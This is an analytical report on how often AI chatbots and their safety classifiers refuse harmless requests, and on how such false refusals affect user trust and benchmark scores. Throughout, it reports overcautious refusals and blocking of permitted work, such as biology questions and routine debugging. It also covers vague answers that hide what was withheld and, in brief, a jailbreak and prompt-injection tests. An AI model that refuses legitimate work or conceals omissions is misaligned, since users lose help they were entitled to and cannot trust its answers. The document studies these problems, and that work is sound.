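Other refusals come from a separate classifier, which scores the request or the answer and stops the model, even when the model might have answered well. The filter on Claude Opus 5 works in two stages, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, much like the one Cunningham and colleagues describe.

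Anthropic offers its most capable model in two versions. Fable 5 is open to everyone and has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model). Mythos 5 is the same model with some of those classifiers lifted for approved organisations. If Fable 5 refuses a question that Mythos 5 answers, a classifier almost certainly caused the refusal, rather than the model itself.

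### Benchmarks of borderline prompts

Researchers built the first over-refusal benchmarks to test a model's training. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) has 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, so a model can't get a perfect score by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts.

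Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used language models to create the test prompts for *OR-Bench*. One model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote them into harmless ones on the same subject, and several other models then voted on whether each result was safe. This produced about 80,000 prompts, including a harder subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

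The scores on both benchmarks from those years are now out of date. Anthropic's current test uses its own prompts, which cover sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table shows the share of these prompts that each model refused, with and without the system prompt, which is the set of instructions Anthropic adds to every conversation on claude.ai.

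| Model | No system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.03% | – |

These rates are very low, and the system prompt accounts for most of the refusals. On a matching set of harmful prompts, the system prompt also raised Fable 5.1's rate of safe responses from 94.67% to 99.53%.

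Whether that is a good trade depends on how common harmful prompts are. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, these figures would imply about 70 extra refusals of harmless prompts for every harmful answer prevented. The true ratio is probably much lower, because most harmless prompts aren't about sensitive subjects.

#### Why the scores don't carry over to ordinary use

A benchmark of borderline prompts usually overstates how often a model refuses harmless requests in daily use. For example, a chatbot might refuse 10% of harmless borderline prompts and 0.01% of other harmless prompts. If borderline prompts are 1% of its harmless traffic, it refuses about 0.11% of that traffic, so the benchmark rate is about 90 times the daily rate. The harder part of *OR-Bench* is even less representative because Cui and colleagues chose prompts that models had refused.

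A benchmark can also greatly understate how often harmless requests are stopped. Anthropic ran the tests in the table without the classifiers it uses in production, so the 0.01% for Fable 5 excludes requests that would be stopped by the filter that caused most of its users' complaints. The prompts were also single messages, without the files and search results that can set off the filter in ordinary use.

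### Rates from real traffic

Production figures avoid the problem of unrepresentative prompts, but companies count different things. Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that Anthropic's early filter against weapons-related requests raised the refusal rate on a sample of production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues reported the figure mentioned earlier, 0.05% of queries, for the newer version. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it counted sessions rather than queries.

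| System | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Early constitutional classifiers (2025) | 0.38 points more refusals | Sampled production traffic |
| Newer constitutional classifiers (2026) | 0.05% | Queries |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback |
| Fable 5, August 2026 | Down about 85% | Biology-related fallbacks |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Down about 60% | Interventions per session in Claude Code |

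It would be easy to conclude from the table that Fable 5's filter fired up to a hundred times as often as the newer constitutional classifiers. Part of that difference could come from the unit. If a filter flags a share *f* of requests, independently of one another, and a session has *n* requests, then

share of sessions with at least one flag = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* = 0.05% and *n* = 100, this comes to 4.9%. Most chats are much shorter than that, and Fable 5's classifiers also cover far more subjects, so they almost certainly fire more often per request. The published figures are not enough to calculate how much more often.

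A count of flags also understates how many answers change, because one wrong flag near the start of a long conversation can affect dozens of them. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, after a fallback on Fable 5 or 5.1, the conversation stays on the weaker Opus model until the user switches back. The message that triggered the filter is still in the conversation and can trigger it again, so Anthropic suggests editing it before switching back.

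#### A moving target

The June figure soon went out of date. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 shortly after the launch and brought it back on 1 July with an extra classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that this classifier blocked over 99% of attempts to use the jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that prompted US export controls on the model. The personal blog rentierdigital.xyz notes that Anthropic had warned some routine coding and debugging would now fall back too.

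Anthropic then loosened the biology filter in August and the cybersecurity filter in September, when it released Fable 5.1. According to company figures that the blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the new release had 60% fewer false positives from the cybersecurity filter and 85% fewer biology flags on benign questions.

The 85% reduction is probably the August improvement counted again. Anthropic says it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, and the help page dates the last biology update to 6 August. A reader who treated the two announcements as separate reductions would think that biology fallbacks had fallen by 98% from their original level (1 − 0.15 × 0.15), but the evidence supports only an 85% reduction.

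Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives no fallback rate for Fable 5.2, which was released in November 2026. The filter still sends many biology and cybersecurity questions to older Opus models, but users of the newest model have less information about how often this happens than Fable 5 users had in June.

### Deliberate blocks and classifier errors

Most of the biology fallbacks in June were intentional. Anthropic was not confident that its older, narrow filter could stop a well-resourced attacker, and it didn't want to delay the model while it built a more precise filter. It therefore had Opus 4.8 answer most of the biology and chemistry requests sent to Fable 5, including harmless ones such as a student's question about how cells divide.

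To narrow the filter, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what it should block, describing harmless uses in more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the new rules. Anthropic then used the rules to produce new training data, retrained the filter and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use requests.

The 85% figure allows a rough estimate of the June filter's precision. Of every 100 biology fallbacks under that filter, about 15 remain under the new one. If the new filter still catches everything Anthropic wants it to catch, at most about 15 of the original 100 were requests of that kind, and at least about 85% of the biology fallbacks at launch were triggered by questions the company is now willing to let Fable 5 answer.

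This inference from a relative figure could be somewhat off, because the new classifier may miss some requests that the old one rightly caught, and the 85% comes from Anthropic's own testing. It is still more informative than the session rate. Within biology, the great majority of the old filter's flags were wrong by the standard that Anthropic adopted two months later, although "under 5% of sessions" makes the filter sound seldom wrong.

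Companies' use of the term "false positives" makes it hard to tell deliberate blocks from errors. In August, Anthropic's use of the term included very low-risk requests that the filter stops because they fall within its safety margin. The system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which excludes those requests. The same card reports both a wider safety margin for cybersecurity and fewer false positives. Both can be true under its definition, but a programmer whose harmless request falls within the margin is still blocked.

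Anthropic also blocks some whole activities because attackers use them more than defenders do. For example, Fable 5.1 may look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic acknowledges that some people search compiled programs for innocent reasons. A better classifier wouldn't help them, because the rule itself excludes what they do.

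#### Evidence of actual errors

Of the tests in the system card, the one on defensive programming comes closest to measuring errors. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out purely defensive sessions, such as fixing a known flaw or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than the filters on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 did.

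This is a better test than made-up prompts because people actually sent these requests. It can't give a false-positive rate for ordinary use, since Anthropic sampled only cybersecurity-related traffic. The language model that sorted the sessions may also make some of the same mistakes as the classifier, and any harmless session it mislabeled as an attack would drop out of the test.

As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for some requests that are stopped before Claude has written anything, if they trip the biology, distillation or AI-development classifiers. It says false-positive rates are lowest in these categories. Cybersecurity is the main category exempt from this charge, so it presumably has the highest rate. The company evidently has estimates good enough to base billing on, but it publishes only the ranking.

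Users' complaints are consistent with this but don't show how often harmless requests are stopped. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes sessions that stopped in the middle of harmless tasks, and a joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". When Anthropic apologised for an undisclosed safeguard and made it visible, it told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

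### OpenAI's cybersecurity checks

OpenAI publishes less about its error rates. Its *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers developers who use its models through the API, warns that legitimate security research or defensive work "may occasionally be flagged". The company expects the checks to affect only a small portion of traffic but gives no figure. Codex, its coding agent, has different safeguards, so a rate measured on the API wouldn't apply there.

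The share of traffic blocked would also be the wrong measure of harm because, while Anthropic's filter usually acts on a request, OpenAI's can act on an account. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off access to its most capable cybersecurity models. If a developer gives each customer a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the one customer, after warnings and a review by a person. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access.

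For example, one of 500 employees using such a model might test the company's own defences in a way that looks like an attack. All 500 could lose access, even if that person's messages were a tiny share of the traffic. People who need access back before a seven-day period ends can appeal to OpenAI's support staff. The number of successful appeals would give a minimum for the number of mistakes, as it does for social media platforms, but OpenAI doesn't provide that number.

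### What outside testers ran into

In June 2026, independent testers ran large sets of harmless questions through Fable 5, mainly to measure its capabilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects their results, which also show how often the filter stopped harmless questions.

Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into one Intelligence Index, recorded fallback on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Fable 5 refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks in which the model works on its own. Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions, but they hardly affected its overall index.

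These rates are higher than "under 5% of sessions" because the tests contain much more science than ordinary conversations do. A single task in Agents' Last Exam can also involve many steps, and the filter can trigger at any of them. The testers' figures are therefore compatible with Anthropic's.

In July, the day after Fable 5 returned with its new classifier, a project called BridgeMind reran its coding tests, and the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, according to rentierdigital.xyz. Only 3 of the 12 TypeScript debugging tasks had reached Fable 5. The filter had sent the other 9 to Opus 4.8, and BridgeMind had scored those as zero. Many users took the lower score as proof that Anthropic had made the model worse.

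Nine of the twelve tasks scored zero, so a simple average could not exceed 25. The reported score was 25.9, so the three remaining tasks must have gone almost perfectly, and BridgeMind's scoring must be a little more complicated than an average. The low score fairly reflected what a user got from Fable 5 on those tasks, but it was a very poor measure of how well the model could debug.

All these results are for versions of the filter that Anthropic has since changed, so they can't be used as rates for Fable 5.1 or 5.2.

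### Which model earned the score?

Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when answers from a fallback model were included, so that score describes a mixture of two models. It scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures, which describes the model and its filter together.

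Together, the two figures give a range for Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered, though neither measures it directly. The 37.62-point difference can come only from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions. It can't have refused more than 44.4%, because it answered 55.56% correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% and 100%.

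By the same subtraction, Opus 4.8 supplied 37.62 of the 93.18 points, or about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5. Someone who chose Fable 5 for chemistry because it ranked second would have been relying partly on Opus 4.8's answers.

Including the fallback answers can also hide a difference between models. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9, 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8's. On the roughly 8% of tasks where Opus 4.8 had answered for Fable 5, the comparison was between Opus 4.8 and itself, so Fable 5's lead could have been larger without the filter.

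Agents' Last Exam reports the parts separately, which is the most informative approach. The table shows pass rates when the models ran inside their makers' own coding tools.

| What the evaluators counted | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, tasks it completed itself | 22.8% |
| Fable 5, tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% |
| Fable 5, composite | 22.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5, compared with Fable 5's own tasks | 23.8% |
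| GPT-5.5, compared with the composite | 24.0% |

If 35% of the tasks had been diverted, the weighted average of 22.8% and 17.6% would be 21.0%, so the composite must use a different weighting or set of tasks. The diverted tasks may also have been harder or easier than the rest, so the drop from 22.8% to 17.6% doesn't measure how much worse Opus 4.8 was.

#### Newer scores with the filter on

Anthropic has since published results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In a footnote quoted by paddo, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" intervened. The tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, and paddo points out that none of the subjects is cybersecurity. The interventions therefore look like classifier errors.

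The gap is three or four tasks. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could just barely explain a 5.1-point difference if the two runs were independent. Anthropic's explanation is still convincing, because the company can see which tasks triggered the filter. Its wording also suggests that it tested Fable 5.1 with an older filter than the one customers got, so the filter may have reduced performance less for users.

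The nearest comparison for Fable 5.2 is on a different test, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, where Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. The filter seems to have lowered Fable's score very little. The two gaps don't establish a trend, because the tasks are different.

The same results table is also easy to misread because its Fable 5.2 column includes scores of 85.1% on protein design and 76.3% on a cybersecurity test, which only small labels mark as results for Mythos 5.2. A member of the public who asked Fable 5.2 to design a protein could well get an answer from Opus 5. Anthropic was clearer about the original Fable 5, stating plainly that it performed much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because the classifiers sent the work to Opus 4.8.

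Safety scores can also be credited to the wrong model. The security company Gray Swan tested whether Fable 5.1 would obey malicious instructions hidden in material it was working on. According to paddo, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests in one coding test, so that result mainly measured Opus 4.8. In a test with a stronger attacker, all the successful attacks were on answers from a fallback model, and none were on the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself. Because these tests used attacks, their high fallback rates don't show how often filters stop harmless requests.

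### Who gets stopped more often

Refusal rates can differ between languages, subjects and people as well as between professions. Most studies that looked for such differences tested older systems.

For *(S)elected Moderation* (2024), AI Forensics, a European non-profit that audits online platforms, asked chatbots about elections in several languages. Microsoft's Copilot was supposed to decline such questions, but it blocked about 90% of them in English and fewer than 30% in German. The rule was either too broad, denying English speakers harmless information about how to vote, or sensible, in which case German speakers were missing its protection. A person who had tried only one language would have had a wrong idea of the chatbot's policy.

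Anthropic's more recent tests can't show whether its models have a similar problem. They cover Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, but the system card pools the refusal rates for all seven. An overall rate of 0.34% could mean 0.34% in every language, or about 2.4% in one and none in the others.

In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), McBain, Cantor and colleagues had 13 clinicians rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide, and put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always gave direct answers to the very-low-risk questions, and no chatbot gave a direct answer to any very-high-risk question. The chatbots hardly distinguished between the intermediate levels of risk. Gemini's overall odds of answering directly were about a tenth of ChatGPT's.

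In Anthropic's newer figures for Claude, Fable 5.1 refused none of the company's harmless prompts about suicide and self-harm without the system prompt, and 0.45% of them on claude.ai. Anthropic wrote the prompts itself and counted refusals, while McBain and colleagues counted direct answers, so the results aren't directly comparable. A chatbot that responds to a question about suicide statistics with only sympathy and a helpline number may not be counted as refusing, even though it hasn't answered the question.

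Refusals can also depend on who the user appears to be. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Victoria Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) gave GPT-3.5 short biographies of invented users before making requests. The model refused requests for censored or illegal information more often when the user was supposedly young, female or Asian-American. It was also more likely to refuse to argue for a political position that the user probably disagreed with. Its refusal rate also varied with the user's favourite American football team. GPT-3.5 is obsolete, so the pattern may not hold for current models, but the method would be easy to repeat on them.

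Some differences between users are now official policy. Anthropic relaxes its biology filter for researchers who pass its verification programme. paddo reports that in September 2026 the programme was open only to organisations in the United States. A virologist in Berlin could therefore get an answer from a different model than a virologist in Boston who asked the same harmless question.

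## What false alarms and refusals do to trust

Someone whose harmless questions keep triggering a filter may stop taking the filter seriously, even when it is right. Psychologists call this the cry wolf effect. Most of the evidence on it comes from research on alarms and weather warnings, much of which predates chatbots. Studies of refusals are newer and mostly measure whether people were satisfied, not what they came to believe.

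### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

People show trust in an alarm through compliance (acting when it sounds) and reliance (relaxing when it is silent). If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast but has never missed a fire, its owner has good reason to check the kitchen before running into the street, and equally good reason to sleep soundly when the detector is quiet. In theory, compliance should depend only on the alarm's precision (the share of its alarms that are correct), and reliance only on how often its silence is correct.

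In practice, false alarms can damage both compliance and reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to steady a drifting ball with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for failures. Three of the four groups had an automated aid that called out when it detected a failure, and the researchers told them in advance what kind of mistakes it would make. Each group did 80 trials, half of them with a failure.

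| Aid | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time to respond when the aid correctly called out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.37 seconds |
| None | – | – | 0.91 seconds (no alarm) |

People whose aid raised false alarms took four times as long to respond to a real alarm as people with an aid that made no errors, and longer than people with no aid. They still accepted 93% of the real alarms, so they probably spent most of the extra time double-checking. Misses did not cause this delay, and people whose aid missed most failures acted at once when it did raise an alarm.

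Even when the aid was silent, students whose aid gave false alarms controlled the ball worse than students with the perfect aid, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. They could have relied on its silence, because this aid never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and conclude that the whole system is unreliable. The frequent interruptions may also have distracted the students. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) likewise reports that an alarm's precision affected both reliance and compliance, but the reliability of its silence did not affect compliance.

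The implied truth effect is a form of reliance, since people who believe a post more when it has no label are trusting the system to label false posts. If the pattern found with alarms also holds for labels, wrong labels would weaken the implied truth effect and make people doubt true posts. This is speculation, because neither experiment involved news or labels.

In the experiment, 44% of the error-prone aid's alarms were false, which is probably a lower share than for Fable 5's biology filter at its launch. But the groups were small, and participants went through dozens of false alarms in a single session.

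Professionals with their own sources of information may react differently. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 497 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore true ones more often or respond to them more slowly. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded, so they evidently did not depend on it.

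### Weather warnings in the laboratory

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether people trust warnings more when fewer of them are false. Students played a game in which they ran a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of play money, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20%. Each night, most players saw a computer's advice on whether to salt. The researchers varied how high the chance of a freeze had to be before the computer advised salting.

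LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014) gives detailed results for 354 participants. The number of missed freezes in the table can be calculated from the counts of advice and false alarms.

| Threshold for advising salt | Nights with advice to salt | Share of these that were false alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Average trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 |
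| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 |

Trust was 0.43 points higher, a little under half a standard deviation, when the share of false alarms was lowest than when it was highest. But people followed the advice less at both extremes than in the middle. Following it less was sensible with the 40% threshold, because the computer missed most of the freezes. The measure of how often people followed advice includes advice not to salt as well as advice to salt, so it mixes compliance with reliance.

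Among people who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to their trust, their decisions or how closely they followed the advice. With the 20% threshold, people who also saw the probability of a freeze followed the advice more and made better decisions than those who saw only the advice. Their trust was also higher, at 2.83 compared with 2.42, though that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09).

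Researchers have cited this experiment on both sides of the debate. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, LeClerc and Joslyn said it was the first controlled experiment they knew of to find a significant, though moderate, cry wolf effect in weather decisions. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, list it among the studies that found no effect. Both descriptions are defensible, because trust varied across the full range of thresholds but not measurably between neighbouring ones. The range was also narrow, and even the most accurate version gave a false alarm more than half the time it advised salting, so the experiment can't show how people treat a warning that is nearly always right.

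### Tornado warnings

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, a share meteorologists call the false-alarm ratio. This ratio is one minus the precision, so it differs from the false-positive rate.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Simmons and Sutter also estimate that the National Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by issuing fewer false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes. But they counted casualties and did not observe whether people ignored warnings, so another difference between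 areas could explain the extra deaths and injuries.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people what they had done after a recent warning. Residents of counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. If the ratio is in percentage points, as the size of the coefficients suggests, the odds of acting fell by about 18% for every ten-point rise in the ratio.

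The explanation is puzzling, however, because residents hardly seemed to notice the false alarms. Most areas had a false-alarm ratio above 50%, but about 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at only 1 or 2 out of 10. These ratings didn't predict whether people acted. It is hard to see how people could lose trust over false alarms they don't remember, unless they learn from them unconsciously. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

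Lim and colleagues found no such link in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The surveys were large enough to contradict the earlier result. Judging from the reported *p*-values, a ten-point rise in the false-alarm ratio could have lowered the odds of acting by at most about 3% in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other, at 95% confidence. The results may differ because nearly 90% of warnings were false in the average respondent's county. Trust may already have fallen as far as it would, so that a few more false alarms made little difference.

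The experiments show that frequent false alarms can slow people down and make them somewhat less trusting. Researchers still disagree about how much occasional false alarms affect behaviour over several years.

Refusals differ from tornado warnings in ways that could make the cry wolf effect stronger. Lim and colleagues found that people reported more relief and gratitude when a predicted tornado didn't come. A student whose homework question is refused has nothing to be relieved about. She also knows her purpose was innocent, so she can recognise the mistake at once, whereas nobody officially tells residents that a tornado warning was false. And she can't ignore a refusal, as she could an alarm, so if she loses trust, she is more likely to reword the question or ask another chatbot.

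### How people rate different refusals

In the user study for *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 Americans each rated eight chatbot replies, 3,840 in all. The researchers gave them a question and a motive to imagine, such as asking "How do vaccines work?" as a medical student with an assignment, or as someone writing a speech that falsely claims vaccines don't work.

GPT-4o had written five kinds of reply to each question: a full answer, a blunt refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal that offered related, safer information, and an answer that deliberately covered the topic only in general terms, without admitting that anything was missing. The researchers call this last kind "partial compliance". The table shows average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

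| Reply | Satisfaction | Would use the chatbot again | Ethically appropriate | Transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.49 | 5.96 | 5.35 |
| Vague partial answer | 4.11 | 4.28 | 5.34 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 3.30 | 4.51 | 4.25 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.78 | 3.24 | 4.25 | 3.58 |
| Blunt refusal | 2.07 | 2.51 | 3.60 | 2.72 |

The vague answer reduced satisfaction less than half as much as the blunt refusal did. Giving a reason helped most with transparency, raising it by about 1.5 points over a blunt refusal. The researchers adapted the three kinds of open refusal from *"As an AI language model, I cannot"* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), which studied how people react to different styles of denial. They cite that study and others as evidence that refusals without a reason are particularly frustrating.

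Companies should be wary of these ratings, because people rated the vague answer the most transparent of the four replies that withheld information, even though it concealed that it was holding something back. They also thought it had largely done what they asked. On a seven-point scale for compliance, it scored only 1.34 points below a full answer, while a blunt refusal scored 4.18 points below. People may have liked the vague answer partly because they didn't realise how much was missing. If so, it is close to a hidden intervention, and its popularity is no evidence that it leaves people well informed.

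#### Did the user's motive matter?

The style of reply explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the reply, while the user's motive explained 0.04%. The researchers conclude that companies should put more effort into writing good refusals than into detecting bad intentions.

The figure for motive is misleadingly low because it averages over answers and refusals. In the study's more detailed regression, participants with a harmful motive rated full answers about 0.3 points less appropriate than participants with a harmless motive did, and blunt refusals about 1.1 points more appropriate. These differences almost cancel out across all the replies. People did distinguish between fair and unfair refusals, though the style of reply still mattered more.

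The same regression contradicts a conclusion of the paper mentioned near the start, that users with malicious aims reacted more negatively to justified refusals than users with harmless aims did to unjustified ones. The researchers based this conclusion on only some of the coefficients. Adding up all the coefficients that apply to each group shows that, after a blunt refusal, users with harmless aims were about 0.7 points less satisfied than users with malicious aims. After a vague answer, the two groups were about equally satisfied.

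All these ratings come from people playing a role, and the researchers couldn't check whether they stayed in it. Someone who really wants to commit fraud may react differently. Every question also looked innocent, such as one about the benefits of a balanced diet, so a refusal would have seemed odd whatever the motive. Because participants rated single exchanges, the study can't show whether trust keeps falling as wrong refusals accumulate.

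### How users vote on refusals

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users ask a question, see answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The users had no assigned motives. A program trained on 3,500 hand-labelled replies sorted the answers into types with 88% accuracy. It separated ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morality, from technical ones, such as "I don't have access to real-time data".

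| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

People preferred an answer to either kind of refusal, but ethical refusals did worse than technical ones. After adjusting for the models involved and features such as reply length, Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by about 21. Pasch suggests that people accept a technical limit as a fact about the system but feel judged by an ethical refusal.

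A simpler explanation could be that the votes depend on how good the other model's answer is. When one model says it can't look up today's gold price, the other may well invent a price, and some voters will prefer the honest refusal. But if a model declines to write a rude joke, the other may write a good one. The votes don't show whether people resented being judged or were disappointed at missing a better answer. Visitors to the site also chose to spend their time comparing chatbots, and some may have been testing the models' limits.

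Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer won about 9 percentage points more often, probably because many of them gave reasons or offered alternatives. People also minded a caveat less when an answer came with it, as the second row of the table shows.

### What people conclude from a refusal

A refusal could lead someone to conclude that the subject is dangerous, that the system suspects her of bad intentions, that it cannot do the task, or that somebody is hiding something. Neither user study tested whether people drew these conclusions. *Let Them Down Easy!* measured how people felt about the reply, and Pasch counted votes. The two studies provide good evidence that people dislike refusals but very little about what people believe afterwards.

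The same reasoning that explains the implied truth effect gives an idea of how a refusal might change someone's belief about danger. Suppose a gardener asks about mixing two fertilisers and thinks there is a 10% chance that doing so is dangerous. She believes the chatbot refuses 90% of dangerous questions and 5% of harmless ones. If it refuses, Bayes' rule gives

P(dangerous, given a refusal) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 67%

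If she has learned from experience that the chatbot refuses 40% of harmless questions, the result is only 20%. The cry wolf effect would then protect her from a false belief when the filter is wrong, but it would also make her more likely to dismiss a refusal she should take seriously. By this reasoning, a mistaken refusal most misleads people who trust the filter and know little about the subject.

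A chemist who knows that a mixture is harmless won't conclude from a refusal that it is dangerous. She has to explain the refusal in some other way, and there is only weak evidence about which explanation people choose.

Participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* rated blunt refusals as fairly inappropriate, so most evidently didn't accept that their requests had been improper. But they knew their own motives and were asking about familiar subjects. Someone asking about an unfamiliar drug might react differently.

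Participants rated how bothered, hurt or distressed the reply had left them feeling. Blunt refusals averaged about 3.5 out of 7, compared with 1.9 for full answers. The difference could mean that people feel accused, or that they are just annoyed at not getting an answer.

Chatbot Arena votes suggest that people forgive "I can't" more readily than "I shouldn't". A company that cared only about user satisfaction would therefore have a reason to present its rules as technical limits, which would mislead users about what the system can do.

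Blunt refusals scored lowest for transparency, but this could mean either that people suspected a hidden motive or only that they noticed the missing explanation. Donald Trump expressed such suspicion when he accused Meta of censorship, but one politician's reaction doesn't show how common it is.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask people to put the same harmless but unfamiliar question to a system, and randomly give them a full answer, a refusal or an error message. They could then ask people how dangerous they think the subject is, whether they think the system suspected the user and whether they think it could have answered. Comparing refusals with error messages would separate the effect of being refused from the effect of not getting an answer. Researchers could then show people a correct answer and repeat the questions to see whether the false beliefs last.

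### When a refusal might raise trust

Ethical refusals did worse in the votes than technical ones, although Pasch sets out reasons to expect the opposite. The argument is that people want AI systems to be well-intentioned as well as competent, so a system can increase trust by declining to help with a crime, which shows that it has limits. A technical refusal only makes a system look incapable. Earlier surveys also found that people generally support ethical safeguards.

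Refusals lost less support when the reason for them was obvious. Pasch ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful content. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of the time and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%. Refusals of prompts about illegal activity won 15% of the time, still far below the 36% for ordinary answers. About 70% of the ethical refusals were of prompts the tool had not flagged, many of them jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Some of these refusals were probably mistakes, though the tool can also miss harmful requests.

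The ratings in *Let Them Down Easy!* show a similar pattern. People with a harmful motive rated a blunt refusal as more appropriate than people with a harmless motive did, but they still rated a full answer higher. A good reason for refusing therefore seems to limit the damage a refusal does, but not to make the refusal beneficial.

In both studies, only the people who wanted the answer were asked, so the results don't cover how a refusal affects anyone else's trust. A parent may trust a chatbot more after seeing it refuse to tell a teenager how to buy drugs, even if the teenager trusts it less. Votes for individual answers can't capture the parent's trust, or show whether someone annoyed by a refusal will later be more confident that the chatbot won't help a stranger steal her identity.

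## Interventions that users were not told about

Users who get a refusal know that the system withheld something, but users subject to a hidden intervention see an ordinary-looking answer and have no reason to question it. OpenAI used hidden interventions in ChatGPT in September 2025 and in its coding tool Codex in February 2026, and Anthropic used one in Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The companies had mentioned these systems in public documents but did not tell users when one had acted on their messages.

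### ChatGPT's safety router

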